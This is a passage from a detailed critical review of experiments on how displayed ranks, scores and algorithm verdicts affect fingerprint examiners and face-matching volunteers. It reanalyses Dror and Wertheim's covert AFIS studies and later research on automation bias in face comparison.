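| Type of list | All false identifications | After removing possible clerical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mate absent | 32 | 9 |
| Mate present, 10 candidates | 13 | 3 |
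| Mate present, 20 candidates | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 49 | 12 |

Mate-absent lists had no mate to identify, so any list with more than one identification had at least two false ones. The 23 errors that the rule removed from these lists must therefore have come from at most 11 lists. A trained examiner is very unlikely to conclude from the evidence that one latent print came from two different fingers, so most of these errors were probably slips.

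The rule removes errors more readily on mate-present lists. If an examiner falsely identified a lookalike and then correctly identified the mate, the list had two identifications, so the rule removed the error even if the examiner had really mistaken the lookalike for a match. The rule also misses some slips, because one wrong click on a mate-absent list leaves a single identification and so stays among the 12. The true number of errors of judgment could therefore be somewhat higher or lower than 12.

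Clerical errors could also produce a cluster of false identifications near the top of the list without any bias. Half of the inserted mates were at rank 1. If the software moved to the next candidate after each click, a double click on a mate at rank 1 would record a false identification at rank 2. Double clicks can't explain the four errors in the 20-candidate lists, because in all four the mate ranked below the candidate the examiner wrongly identified. They could explain some of the 13 errors in the shorter lists.

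After the removal, errors still tended to occur near the top of the list. The trend was significant in the lists of 10 (p = .007) but not in the lists of 20 (p = .090). On mate-present lists, the trend was based on three errors and was not significant (p = .100). Dror and Wertheim attribute this to a lack of statistical power, which is a fair explanation, but three errors are too few to support a conclusion either way.

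### Did the top candidates simply look more similar?

The most serious objection to reading the cluster as bias is that the non-mates nearest the top may also have been the most similar to the latent print. The researchers moved the mate to different positions but do not describe shuffling the other candidates, and in their next experiment they treated reordering as a separate condition. The non-mates therefore seem to have stayed in the order in which the software ranked them by similarity to the latent print. A more similar candidate is more likely to fool an examiner wherever it appears, so false identifications would cluster at the top even if examiners never noticed the ranks.

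It would also explain why the cluster covers both rank 1 and rank 2. When the researchers inserted a mate at rank 1, the non-mate that the software had ranked highest presumably moved down to rank 2.

Dror and Wertheim concede that, on a list without a mate, an examiner who wrongly identifies the top candidate may have picked it because it was the most similar print available. But when the mate is on the list, it is the better match, so they argue that similarity alone would produce false identifications only on lists without a mate. Some false identifications occurred on lists where the mate was lower down, and they conclude that position must have played a part.

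These examiners had to reach a conclusion on each candidate, and the argument would only apply if they had compared all the candidates and picked the best. An examiner working down the list who meets a close lookalike at rank 1 has not yet seen the mate at rank 15, so similarity alone can produce an error. Even an examiner who had seen all the candidates might not have recognised the mate as the better match, since the examiners failed to identify more than a quarter of the mates they were shown.

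The evidence for the reply is also thin. Of the 17 false identifications on mate-present lists, the clerical rule removed 14 because the examiner had recorded more than one identification on the list. In most of those cases the other identification was probably the mate, which would mean the examiner did not pass over the correct print for one higher up. On the other three lists, all with 10 candidates, the examiner identified only the wrong print. Examiners may sometimes prefer a worse match near the top to a better one below it, but three cases in 1,832 lists are too few to establish this, and ordinary similarity between prints could account for them.

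The results for the mates give another reason to doubt that rank 1 made examiners more willing to say "same". A lower criterion at rank 1 should increase both correct and false identifications there. In the regression for the 10-candidate lists, the rate of false identifications is about 0.64% at rank 1 and 0.11% at rank 5. Under the signal detection model behind $d'$ and $c$, a shift in criterion large enough to explain that gap would raise the share of mates identified from 71%, the rate below rank 1, to about 87%, but examiners identified 74% of the mates at rank 1.

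That calculation is rough, because it includes the possible clerical errors and relies on a simple model. Still, the mates didn't benefit much from being first. Closer resemblance among the top non-mates would produce the cluster without affecting the mates, which is roughly what happened.

The evidence is clearest for candidates whose position the researchers controlled, and there examiners' conclusions barely changed with position. The striking pattern in the false identifications comes from candidates whose position they didn't control. The missing test would show a non-mate that closely resembles the latent print at rank 1 to some examiners and at rank 15 to others, then compare the number of false identifications. Because such errors are rare, the test would need either a very large number of comparisons or deliberately difficult lookalikes.

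### The database and the mix of lists

A collection of prints from 3,000 people contains few close lookalikes. Dror and Wertheim acknowledged this and said they could not tell whether a search of tens of millions would have led to more false identifications. It probably would have, so we can infer little from the 0.09% and 0.02% rates about casework with a national database. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) is a better guide to error rates because it tested practising examiners on prints from searches of the FBI's national system.

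A small database tends to return only mediocre lookalikes, which are usually easy to exclude wherever they rank. The experiment could therefore have missed an effect of rank on false identifications that shows up in large searches.

Dror and Wertheim wrote that most of their lists lacked a mate, as in real casework, but 1,832 of 3,680 is almost exactly half. If the counts worked out from the percentages are right, a quarter of all rank-1 candidates were mates. An examiner who often finds mates has more reason to check the lower candidates carefully than one who seldom does, so in a laboratory with a lower hit rate, attention to the bottom of the list might fall further than it did here.

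On the other hand, the examiners were working professionals who believed the cases were real, and each made thousands of decisions. Few experiments on forensic judgment have all three of these strengths. The researchers also used poor latent prints, for which expectations should matter most, so the small effect on missed mates is more reassuring than it would be with clear prints.

In casework, a second examiner normally verifies an identification before it counts. Verification would probably catch most double clicks and some errors of judgment. Laboratories check exclusions less often, so a mate that the first examiner dismisses at rank 15 may not be looked at again. A difference of a few percentage points in missed identifications, which this study could not rule out, might therefore matter more in practice than the handful of false identifications that received most of the attention.

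### How later papers describe the study

Accounts of the experiment have come to overstate its results. In the abstract of the 2012 article, Dror and colleagues write that the position of the mate affected examiners' false exclusions and false inconclusives. This leaves out that the share of missed mates was nearly the same at the top and the bottom of the list, and that the claim depends on an interaction with time. Dror and Wertheim were more careful in the abstract of the 2011 report, writing that position affected examiners especially when comparison times were short. They also said there that it would be premature to recommend best practice from this study alone.

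*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* goes further. In its summary, the researchers randomised the order of the search results, and the examiners spent more time on whichever print happened to be at the top and more often called it a match, whether or not it was one. Three parts of this differ from the 2011 report:

- The researchers varied the position of the mate. They do not report randomising the rest of the list in this experiment.
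- The analysis of time covered the mates only, so it does not show that examiners spent longer on whatever print was first.
- Examiners did not identify the mate significantly more often at the top. They did make more false identifications there, but of non-mates that the software had probably placed there for their resemblance to the latent print.

The difference matters because full randomisation would have answered the similarity objection. If the order had been random, the top non-mate would have been no more similar to the latent print, on average, than any other, and a cluster of false identifications at rank 1 would have been good evidence of bias. Someone who knows the study only from that summary would wrongly think it had answered the objection.

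Gibb and Riemen cite the 2012 article for the claim that both a candidate's position and its score can influence examiners' judgments, but its abstract describes manipulating only position. The evidence on scores comes from the other two experiments in the 2011 report, where Dror and Wertheim found weaker effects than for rank.

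## Tests that altered the displayed scores and reshuffled fingerprint lists

Dror and Wertheim ran two more experiments, which researchers cite far less often than the first. Each used the same covert method and list lengths but a new set of latent prints, and each again produced about 55,200 comparisons. Both appear in the 2011 report, a "Final Draft" whose text and tables often disagree.

### Stretching the scores and shuffling the images

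In a manipulation they call spreading, Dror and Wertheim raised the highest scores on a list and lowered the lowest, but kept every candidate at the same rank. They expected examiners who trusted scores to make more false identifications of candidates with raised scores.

Spreading widens the gap between the first and second scores. *Next Generation Identification system* describes validation studies at the FBI Laboratory in which that gap was the best indicator that the rank-1 candidate was the mate. An examiner who had learned to rely on the gap in casework would get a misleading signal from a spread list with a non-mate on top.

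The other manipulation, reordering, paired images with scores at random. A poor lookalike could appear at rank 1 with the best score, and the mate could appear far down the list with a weak one. Reordering changes rank and score together, so either could cause any effect it has, and only spreading tests the score by itself.

Experiment 2 used both manipulations, although Dror and Wertheim wrote in its method section that they changed the scores "rather than changing the order of the prints". They almost certainly did reorder some lists, because the results give separate mean scores for mates on reordered lists (1,539) and on lists in the original order (2,936). They do not explain how they randomized the order. Experiment 3 combined both manipulations with the four mate positions from Experiment 1.

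### Missed mates

| Result | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mates missed | 304 of 1,224 (24.8%) | 285 of 1,832 (15.6%) |
| Odds of a miss on reordered lists | 47% higher (p = .004) | 7% lower (p = .568) |
| Odds of a miss with spread scores | 16% lower (p = .186) | 9% lower (p = .467) |
| Effect of list length | None detected (p = .766) | None detected (p = .762) |
| Effect of the mate's position | Not tested | None detected (p = .884) |

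The reordering result in Experiment 2 is the clearest evidence from the three experiments that the list can change examiners' conclusions. Examiners missed about 21% of mates on lists in the original order and 28% on reordered lists, assuming the mates were divided evenly between the two kinds of list, which fits the published standard error. The 95% interval for the difference is roughly 2 to 12 percentage points. The result would remain significant after a strict correction for the nine effects of this kind that Dror and Wertheim tested across the three experiments.

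The examiners didn't know the images had been shuffled, so they had reason to think a mate with a low rank and a modest score was an unlikely match. They missed such mates more often. The result therefore does not predict what would happen if a laboratory told its examiners that the order was random.

Experiment 3 did not reproduce the effect, possibly because the researchers had already fixed the mate's position, so reordering may have moved only the non-mates. But in that case, the mate's position should still have affected how often examiners missed it, and they missed mates at the bottom of a list about as often as those at the top. A mate at the bottom had a low rank and presumably a low score, much like many mates on the reordered lists in Experiment 2.

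Experiment 3 may have used easier latent prints, because examiners missed fewer mates and the mates' scores were higher on average. Expectations should matter less when the prints are clear. But this explanation does not fit Experiment 1 well, which had the highest miss rate of the three and a gap of only 2.4 points between top and lower positions. The three experiments suggest that examiners make fewer identifications when the mate is low on the list, though the loss is probably smaller than the seven per hundred mates in Experiment 2.

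Dror and Wertheim also found that reordering mattered most in quick comparisons. If they again used natural logarithms of seconds, their model predicts that examiners who spent 20 seconds on a comparison would miss 36% of mates on lists in the original order and 60% on reordered lists. At two minutes the figures are 25% and 29%, and the two rates are equal at just over three minutes. They suggest that examiners in a hurry deferred to the score, which was usually high for mates on the lists in the original order. As in the first experiment, though, the examiners chose how long to look, so the time may reflect how difficult a pair was.

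For Experiment 3, Dror and Wertheim used stepwise selection, a method that starts with many factors and combinations of factors and discards those that do not improve the model's fit. Six factors can combine in 15 pairs, and some pairs will seem important by chance. The published p-values are not adjusted for this selection, so they overstate the certainty of the factors and combinations that remained.

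The resulting model is hard to believe because it implies that examiners missed more mates the longer they looked, except when the mate was at the top of a list with spread scores. Dror and Wertheim call the direction surprising. They also describe separate results for mates at the high, low and bottom positions, although the published model merges all three. They round the coefficients for the score to the nearest 0.001, but the scores average about 4,000. This rounding could change the predicted odds of a miss by a factor of seven or more, so readers can't check the model's predictions from the report.

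### False identifications on shuffled lists

Examiners made 31 false identifications in Experiment 2, 10 of them on lists that contained the mate. The errors again clustered near the top. Each step down the list lowered the odds of a false identification by about 70% in lists of 10 and 97% in lists of 20. In Experiment 3, examiners made 22 false identifications, six on lists that contained the mate. Dror and Wertheim do not report where on the lists these errors occurred.

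Errors in the first experiment could have clustered at the top of the list because the non-mates there looked most like the latent print. Randomly reordering the lists could test this, because the image at rank 1 would then be no more similar to the latent print, on average, than the one at rank 10. If errors still cluster at the top, similarity cannot be the whole explanation.

Dror and Wertheim did not report that comparison. They tested only the overall effect of each factor because there were so few errors that some combinations of conditions perfectly separated errors from correct decisions, which prevents a logistic regression from producing a usable estimate. They could have avoided this problem by listing the rank of each false identification on the reordered lists. About 15 errors would be enough if they clustered strongly at rank 1. If position made no difference, each error on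 a shuffled list of 10 would be equally likely to fall at any rank, and the chance of five or more out of 15 landing at rank 1 would be about 1%.

Examiners made 16 of the 31 errors on lists of 10, where the odds of a false identification were 3.4 times as high on reordered lists as on the others (p = .025). A rough estimate from the published coefficients is that about 11 or 12 of those 16 errors came from reordered lists. The odds of an error fell so steeply down the list that nearly all 16 must have been in the first four places, so most errors on the reordered lists were near the top too. Nearly all 15 errors on lists of 20 were at rank 1 or 2, and a few of those probably also came from reordered lists.

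If the researchers shuffled the images as they describe, similarity alone probably does not explain the cluster. But the errors look suspiciously quick. With the same assumption about logarithms, the model for lists of 20 gives a 15% chance that an examiner who looked at a rank-1 non-mate for five seconds would identify it, and a 0.04% chance after a minute. An examiner misled by a close lookalike would normally have studied the details, so an identification within five seconds is more likely to be a wrong click.

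Dror and Wertheim report removing possible clerical errors only from the first experiment. Such errors could favour the top of the list, for example if an extra click while submitting one list registered on the first candidate of the next.

Deference to rank 1 could also produce quick false identifications, but this can't have been common. Experiment 2 had 2,456 lists without a mate, each with a non-mate at rank 1, and examiners made only 31 false identifications across all ranks and all lists. Even if all 31 came from deference to rank 1 on lists without a mate, that would be about one such list in 80. As in the first experiment, the collection of known prints was probably too small to contain many close lookalikes, for which deference would do the most harm.

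There is only weak evidence that either manipulation changed the number of false identifications. Reordering was associated with more false identifications on lists of 10 but fewer on lists of 20 (p = .241), with no clear overall effect. Spreading the scores was associated with 2.8 times the odds of a false identification on lists of 20, which Dror and Wertheim describe as an effect although the p-value is .072. On lists of 10, spreading was associated with lower odds (p = .442). Examiners might still be more likely to misidentify a lookalike with an exceptional score, but these experiments were too small to show it.

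### Whether examiners ignored the scores

In Experiment 3, the displayed scores affected how long examiners looked at the matching print, although Dror and Wertheim write in their abstract that its score did not affect examiners. Judging by the published analysis, examiners spent about 13% longer on the matching print when it had its original score than when the researchers had spread the scores (p = .003). Dror and Wertheim inexplicably call this result "almost" significant. Because they chose which lists had altered scores, the difference is better evidence of influence than a correlation between score and time would be.

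Examiners also spent longer on mates with higher scores (p < .001). Judging by the published test statistic and the variation in scores, comparisons were about 9% longer for each extra 1,000 points. Dror and Wertheim suggest that spreading shortened the comparisons because it lowered the mates' average score, from 4,331 to 3,822 in this experiment, but a drop of that size would account for only about a third of the difference in time. The score accounted for only about 1% of the variation in viewing time, so Dror and Wertheim exaggerate a small effect when they describe scores as "very important" for the time spent on a candidate.

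Part of the link between scores and the time examiners spent may come from how similar the prints were rather than from the displayed number. On lists the researchers did not reorder, mates with higher scores usually resembled the latent print more closely, and examiners may spend longer confirming a good match than rejecting a poor one.

Examiners also missed higher-scoring mates less often in Experiment 2 (p = .008). Again, they would probably miss fewer of the closest matches even if they never saw a score. On the reordered lists, the scores did not depend on how closely the prints matched, because the researchers assigned them at random. Dror and Wertheim could have tested for the same pattern on those lists alone, but they report only an analysis of all the mates together.

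The spread lists in Experiment 2 provide a fairer test of whether scores change conclusions, but the reported mean scores for mates contain an obvious error. They are 2,902 on spread lists and 15,579.8 on lists with the original scores. The second figure is almost certainly 1,557.98 with the decimal point misplaced, since the overall average then agrees with the averages for reordered and unshuffled lists. On that reading, spreading nearly doubled the mates' average score. Examiners missed about three fewer mates per hundred on spread lists, with a rough 95% interval from eight fewer to two more. A difference in this direction is expected if high scores encourage examiners to identify a candidate, but chance could easily produce one this large.

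The examiners may also not have known what the scores meant, which came from NIST's research software. Dror and Wertheim do not say whether the examiners were familiar with its scale. Examiners who have used the same commercial system for ten years and learned which scores mates tend to get might respond more strongly. A better test would show such examiners the same pair at the same rank, but give half of them a high score and the rest a low one.

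Experiment 3 also casts doubt on the most robust finding of the first experiment, that examiners spend longer on the mate when it is at the top of the list. The mate's position had no detectable effect on viewing time (p = .299), and the experiment was large enough that a difference of about a fifth between the top and the lower positions would very probably have shown up. Dror and Wertheim do not discuss the conflict, and their conclusions rely on the first experiment.

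Dror and Wertheim describe procedures that required examiners to judge every candidate, but they count 443 comparisons in Experiment 2 and 874 in Experiment 3 as "pending", without defining the term. Of these, 428 and 871 respectively were comparisons with non-mates on lists that contained the mate. Some examiners probably stopped after finding the mate. This affected only about 3% of the non-mates on those lists, but it would slightly reduce the number of false identifications lower on the lists.

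### Replications

No one appears to have published a replication of any of the three experiments with fingerprint examiners by October 2026. Similar recent studies did not vary the rank or the score. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches*, for example, measured only examiners' accuracy and consistency.

*Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts* (Aggadi, Coon and Busey, 2025) asked 56 US examiners to judge 14 mated pairs on which earlier examiners had disagreed, some choosing identification and others inconclusive. It told all the examiners that the known print was the first candidate from a search of a million records. The study was about stress and personality, so it kept the rank constant. Telling half of the examiners that the print was the eighth candidate would have tested whether rank changes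 how much agreement between prints they require, on the ambiguous pairs where it should matter most.

The Organization of Scientific Area Committees for Forensic Science (OSAC), the US body that drafts forensic standards, has given little attention to the lack of replications. Its *Effects of contextual information during friction ridge examinations* (2025) calls for more research on how case information affects fingerprint examiners and gives it medium priority. The document cites Dror and Mnookin's 2010 article on the risks of AFIS, but not the covert experiments that followed it.

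A year later, OSAC's *Best Practice Recommendations for the Use of Automated Biometric Identification Systems (ABIS)* (2026) advised laboratories to weigh the "improved accuracy" from seeing rank and score against the potential for bias. Its bibliography, described as not exhaustive, lists no experiment on examiners. Better accuracy is plausible because the mate is often at rank 1, but Dror and Wertheim's experiments can't show whether it occurs, because they did not compare examiners who saw ranks and scores with examiners who did not.

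Vendors may soon give examiners another number. Ray (2025), in *Likelihood Ratio Model in AFIS*, described a tool from IDEMIA, his employer, that would calculate a likelihood ratio for a latent print and a candidate. He tested it on true sources and on close non-matches, which were the highest-scoring wrong fingers in the database for each latent print. With eight minutiae marked, the ratio favoured a common source for 18% of the close non-matches and favoured different sources for 28% of the true sources. With 13 minutiae, the figures were 17% and 2%. Ray concluded that a ratio above 1 was not enough to support an identification and that the tool needed a full validation study. Nobody has yet tested whether examiners who see the ratio would catch the software's errors.

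## Experiments that show people an algorithm's answer beside a pair of faces

The covert fingerprint tests produced too few false identifications to show whether displaying a score causes them. Face comparison is easier to study because ordinary people often make mistakes, so a few dozen volunteers produce enough errors to measure. People comparing unfamiliar faces are wrong up to 20% of the time, even with good photographs taken in similar light, according to *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018). In the experiments described here, a volunteer sees one pair of faces with an algorithm's answer, real or invented, and decides whether they show the same person. Most of the researchers had passport gates in mind, where an officer supervises software that compares travellers with their passport photographs.

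### Right and wrong labels

Fysh and Bindemann ran three experiments, each with 30 students and the same 210 pairs of photographs. In 195 pairs both photographs showed the same person, and in 15 they showed two people who looked alike. Each pair had a coloured label: green for "same", red for "different" or yellow for "unresolved". No algorithm was involved. The researchers made 60% of the labels right, 20% wrong and 20% unresolved, and rotated them so that different students saw the same pair with different labels. They told the first group to ignore the labels, and the second to check each pair carefully because some labels were wrong. The table shows how often the students were correct:

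| Instruction | Type of pair | Right label | "Unresolved" | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | Same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels | Different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check each pair | Same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check each pair | Different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

Students who were trying to ignore the labels still did 8 or 9 points worse when the label was wrong. Those who were checking each pair were swayed more, especially when two lookalikes were labelled "same". They did 21 points worse with that label than with "unresolved", but only one point better with a correct "different" label. This is worrying for anyone who relies on a person to catch a false match.

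Fysh and Bindemann tried to build up the third group's trust in the labels. These students saw no wrong labels in the first 140 pairs, and for the first 70 they were told after each answer whether it was correct. When wrong labels appeared among the last 70 pairs, accuracy was 25 points lower on mislabelled matches than on correctly labelled ones, and 39 points lower on mislabelled mismatches. The 39-point figure is imprecise because it rests on only 30 answers, one from each student. But the direction is plausible, and an examiner whose software has been right for months is in a similar position.

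The students knew that most labels were right, but this was true only of the "same" labels. In every block of 70 pairs for the first two groups, 39 of the 40 "same" labels were correct, compared with 3 of the 16 "different" labels. The researchers had mislabelled matches and mismatches at the same rate, but there were so few mismatches that most "different" labels fell on matches. A student who rejected a match because of a red "different" label was trusting an overall accuracy rate that did not apply to those labels. In a candidate list, where nearly every candidate is a non-mate, the "same" labels would be the unreliable ones.

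### Distraction or a moved threshold

Fysh and Bindemann suggested that students who trusted the labels might have been attending to them instead of the faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) tested this explanation in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* with 376 paid volunteers in Maryland. Each received a paper booklet with 12 difficult pairs of faces, half of them matches, and two easy pairs of celebrities. The researchers excluded 33 people who got the celebrity pairs wrong. Of the other 343, 120 saw the faces without labels, 120 read that a person had already judged each pair, and 103 read that a computer had.

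The supposed judgment, either "same person" on green or "different people" on orange, appeared on the same page as the faces. Each pair carried the "same person" label for half of the volunteers who saw labels and the "different people" label for the other half, so the labels were right exactly half the time and gave no information about whether the faces matched.

Volunteers answered on a seven-point scale from −3, absolutely certain that these were different people, through 0, not sure, to +3, absolutely certain that they were the same person. Counting any rating above 0 as "same" gives these results:

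| Label | Matches called "same" | Mismatches called "same" | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 19% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 72% | 25% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 66% | 17% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The "same" label made volunteers readier to accept both matches and mismatches, and the "different" label made them less ready to accept either, as a shift in criterion would. The criterion moved by about the same amount in each direction from its value without labels. The 95% intervals for the two labels did not overlap for the criterion, but they did for sensitivity (d′). If the labels had drawn attention away from the faces, volunteers would have recognised fewer matches and accepted more mismatches with either label, and d′ would have dropped. Sensitivity was slightly lower with the "same" label, so a small distraction remains possible, but it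 can't account for the pattern.

On average, volunteers rated a pair of faces 0.39 points higher with the "same" label than with the "different" one, and the difference was significant for six of the 12 pairs when analyzed individually. Most answers probably didn't change. Howard and colleagues describe the effect as a shift of a full step along the scale, but this applies to the middle of the scale, where a label could move an answer from "not sure" to "somewhat certain" that the faces showed the same person.

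The data also fit a cruder explanation, that volunteers sometimes copied the label. If they had judged 93% of the pairs as the unlabelled group did and copied the label on the other 7%, they would have called 72% of matches and 25% of mismatches "same" under the "same" label, and 65% and 18% under the "different" label. These figures are within a percentage point of what Howard and colleagues found. A shift in threshold with constant sensitivity fits about equally well. The full set of ratings somewhat favours the threshold explanation, because copying labels with complete confidence would have lowered the overall measure of discrimination by more than the tiny differences they found. Still, the experiment is stronger evidence against distraction than against occasional copying.

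The label had about the same effect whether it supposedly came from a person or a computer. Before starting, 18% of the volunteers asked about other people's ability to identify someone said they did not trust it, compared with 8% of those asked about computers. Yet the "same" label raised the share of mismatched pairs that volunteers accepted as the same person by 8.7 percentage points when it supposedly came from a computer and 8.3 points when it supposedly came from a person. Volunteers seem to have treated the label as a second opinion and given no extra weight to a computer's. They had no information about how accurate either source was, though, and might have responded differently to a system with a known record.

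### When the algorithm is better than the person

The labels in these two studies were wrong far more often than a modern algorithm is, and the researchers assigned the wrong ones without regard to which pairs an algorithm would misjudge. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, used more realistic errors. They ran a real face recognition algorithm on a standard test of difficult pairs, then reversed its answers on the pairs closest to its threshold, where a real system is most likely to go wrong. Volunteers did half of the test alone and the other half with the system's answers, except for a control group that had no help on either half. In most of the five experiments, the researchers told volunteers how accurate the system was.

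Highly accurate systems made the volunteers considerably more accurate, but never as accurate as the system itself. In the first two experiments, the system got 82 of 84 pairs right. The 101 people who used it improved from 76% to 85% correct, so they still made about 12 or 13 errors on 84 pairs, compared with the two they would have made by copying every answer.

In another experiment, Carragher and Hancock made the system err only on pairs that people normally judge correctly more than 89% of the time. Volunteers often accepted even these errors, and they overruled many of the system's correct answers. In *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task*, Bartlett, Carragher and colleagues later compared the results with statistical models of how two judges can pool their opinions. The volunteers performed like some of the least efficient models.

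In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) told 160 American volunteers that the system was 95% accurate, which meant two errors in 40 pairs. The volunteers' accuracy rose from 82.2% alone to 91.3% with the system's answers, still below the system's own 95%. By a calculation from the published averages, a typical volunteer corrected 1.1 of the system's two errors but overturned about 2.6 of its 38 correct answers. On the two pairs the system got wrong, volunteers were right about 78% of the time when working alone and 55% when they could see its answer.

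People can therefore rely on an algorithm too much and too little in the same session, although this literature usually uses "automation bias" to mean only relying too much. Volunteers who trusted the system gained more from it, but in an exploratory analysis they also accepted more of its errors (p = .044, with only 30 people in the distrustful group). Carragher and colleagues found that 15 of the 160 reached 100%, and that those who matched or beat the system tended to be good at the task to begin with. After reading that the system was 95% accurate, but before using it, 127 of the 160 predicted that they would score lower than that.

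People in experiments like these have a hard time acting as a safeguard because they and the algorithms tend to find the same pairs difficult. Carragher and colleagues note that, in the earlier experiments, people and algorithms were more likely to make mistakes on the same faces. If that also holds for trained examiners, a close non-match that the software mistakes for a match will often be hard for the examiner too.

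### A score or a verdict

Carragher and Hancock's second experiment found no extra benefit from showing volunteers a similarity rating between 0 and 1 alongside the algorithm's verdict of "same" or "different". In theory, the rating should help because it shows how close the decision was, so people can rely on the algorithm when the score is far from its threshold and on their own eyes when it is close. The volunteers could answer only "same" or "different", so the experiment could not have shown any effect on their confidence.

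Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, also asked participants how confident they were. They showed people living in London 160 pairs of male faces, chosen to reflect the city's ethnic mix. Only 16 pairs (10%) were mismatches, because few travellers carry someone else's passport. The researchers used the real output of an algorithm that was right on all 160 pairs, and told the volunteers it had been over 99.9% accurate on earlier pairs. One group of 54 saw the algorithm's similarity score, rescaled so that anything above 0.5 meant a match, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". Everyone rated each pair on a six-point scale from "definitely different" to "definitely same", then rated it again with the algorithm's answer in view.

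Both groups improved by almost the same amount, and their sensitivity didn't differ detectably (p = .75). Nobody scored 100%, although anyone could have by following the algorithm. Volunteers' answers to a questionnaire on trust in AI didn't predict how well they used the algorithm. A likelier reason they overruled it is that their judgments of resemblance differed from its scores. A separate group of 111 volunteers rated how alike the faces in each pair looked, and for matches their ratings correlated only moderately with the algorithm's scores (about 0.5).

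The groups did differ in bias, with people who saw only the verdict leaning more towards "match" and so missing more of the rare mismatches. Mueller and colleagues attribute this to the verdict itself, because the volunteers kept seeing "match" with nothing to qualify it. But the gap between the groups was about as large in the ratings people gave before they saw the algorithm's answer for that pair. The bias must have built up over the session, and in the verdict group it appeared within the first 40 pairs. Because the algorithm was nearly always right, its answers amounted to feedback after every pair, and nine times out of ten that feedback was "match". Leaning towards "match" is a sensible response if all errors are equally bad, but not at a border, where missing one impostor is worse than delaying one honest traveller.

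The comparison group of 111 also makes it less clear that the verdict biased anyone. These people judged the same pairs without an algorithm, and their inclination to say "match" was not detectably different from the verdict group's. The score group was less inclined to say "match" than either. On this evidence, the score reduced a bias that people had even without the algorithm. The comparison is imperfect because the 111 had already looked through all the pairs once, and because the score and verdict groups came from two experiments run one after the other, without random assignment between them.

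The score's clearest benefit was its effect on confidence. People who saw it changed their confidence ratings most when it was far from the threshold and least when it was close. For matches, the correlation between the score and the change in confidence was 0.68. It was −0.11 in the verdict group, who became as confident about the borderline pairs as about the obvious ones. Their extra confidence did no harm in this experiment because the algorithm was also right about the borderline pairs. But a system that makes mistakes would make most of them near the threshold, and the verdict group would have had no warning. Mueller and colleagues therefore recommend always showing users the score.

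Their advice depends on how they displayed the score. The volunteers knew that 0.5 was the dividing line, that 1 was the maximum and that the system rarely made mistakes. A fingerprint examiner who sees a score of 2,900 on a vendor's scale doesn't know the equivalent facts unless the laboratory supplies them. Even the rescaled score was not a probability. Every pair in this set that scored above 0.5 was a match, so a score of 0.55 did not mean a 55% chance of a match.

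### From pairs of faces to candidate lists

None of these experiments had a candidate list, so they can't show whether people favour rank 1, lose interest lower down or compare candidates with one another. The researchers also didn't draw their lookalikes from millions of records, as a search does. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (Naser, Tessitore and colleagues, 2026) did vary whether percentages appeared beside lists of 50 faces, but again with untrained people.

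The proportion of matches is another obstacle to applying these results to candidate lists. In most of these tests half of the pairs were matches, and in the two that imitated passport control at least 90% were. In the hypothetical laboratory with 1,000 searches and 20 candidates each, about one candidate in 74 was a mate. A criterion shift that does little harm when most pairs are matches would affect almost only non-mates in that laboratory. If an examiner normally makes one false identification per 1,000 non-mates, lowering the criterion by the difference between Howard and colleagues' two labels (0.22) would raise that rate to about two per 1,000.

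In the covert fingerprint test, Dror and Wertheim's examiners identified 74% of mates at rank 1 and 71% lower down. If rank 1 had influenced them as much as a "same" label, compared with a "different" one, influenced the Maryland volunteers, they would have identified about 78% at rank 1. The rough 95% interval for the observed gap just excludes that seven-point difference. A smaller effect is unsurprising, because rank is a much vaguer hint than a verdict. The comparison also doesn't support the idea that examiners given a ranked list behave like volunteers given a label.

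Professionals could be influenced by an algorithm's answer either less or more than volunteers are. Forensic facial examiners are far better at comparing faces than the public, and someone who sees clearly that two faces differ has less reason to rely on the algorithm's answer. But passport officers in an earlier study were, on average, no better than untrained people. Professionals also work with the same system every day, and volunteers in the 2024 experiment trusted the system more after 40 pairs than before them. Carragher and colleagues suggest that regular users might trust it even more, and call for tests on professionals who have used the technology.

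The volunteers also had little at stake. Most of Howard and colleagues' participants finished the whole booklet within 15 minutes, whereas a facial examiner may spend weeks or months on a case, can decline to reach a conclusion, and may have to defend one in court. Mueller and colleagues suspect that border staff who know the consequences of letting an impostor through would be less biased towards "match", and propose testing police and Border Force officers. The volunteers' conditions are fairly similar to those of an investigator who glances at a gallery for a few minutes and passes a name to a detective.

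## Experiments with lists of candidate faces

Reviewing a face search is harder than judging one pair at a time, as the volunteers did, because the reviewer must compare the probe image with every candidate, choose among faces the software selected for their resemblance, and consider that the right person may not be in the list. People make so many mistakes on this task without a score that showing one could make their decisions much better or much worse.

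### Eight faces and no score

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, built their lists from real Australian passport photographs. They searched a database of more than a million images with commercial software and kept the eight faces it scored as most similar to each applicant. On half of the lists, they replaced the lowest-scoring face with the applicant's own earlier photograph, which for adults was almost ten years old on average. They showed the faces in random positions without scores, so participants had to decide from the photographs alone.

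Participants had to pick the matching face or say that nobody matched. In the first experiment, 36 students were right on 45% of the lists for adults, 41% for adolescents and 39% for children. The second experiment gave everyone 18 seconds per list and added two groups of passport staff:

| Group | People | Lists judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
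| Passport officers who check lists among other duties | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The first two results are worse than they look because half of the lists had no mate, so anyone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%. The officers checked about 60 such lists a day at work, but their accuracy was unrelated to their years of service.

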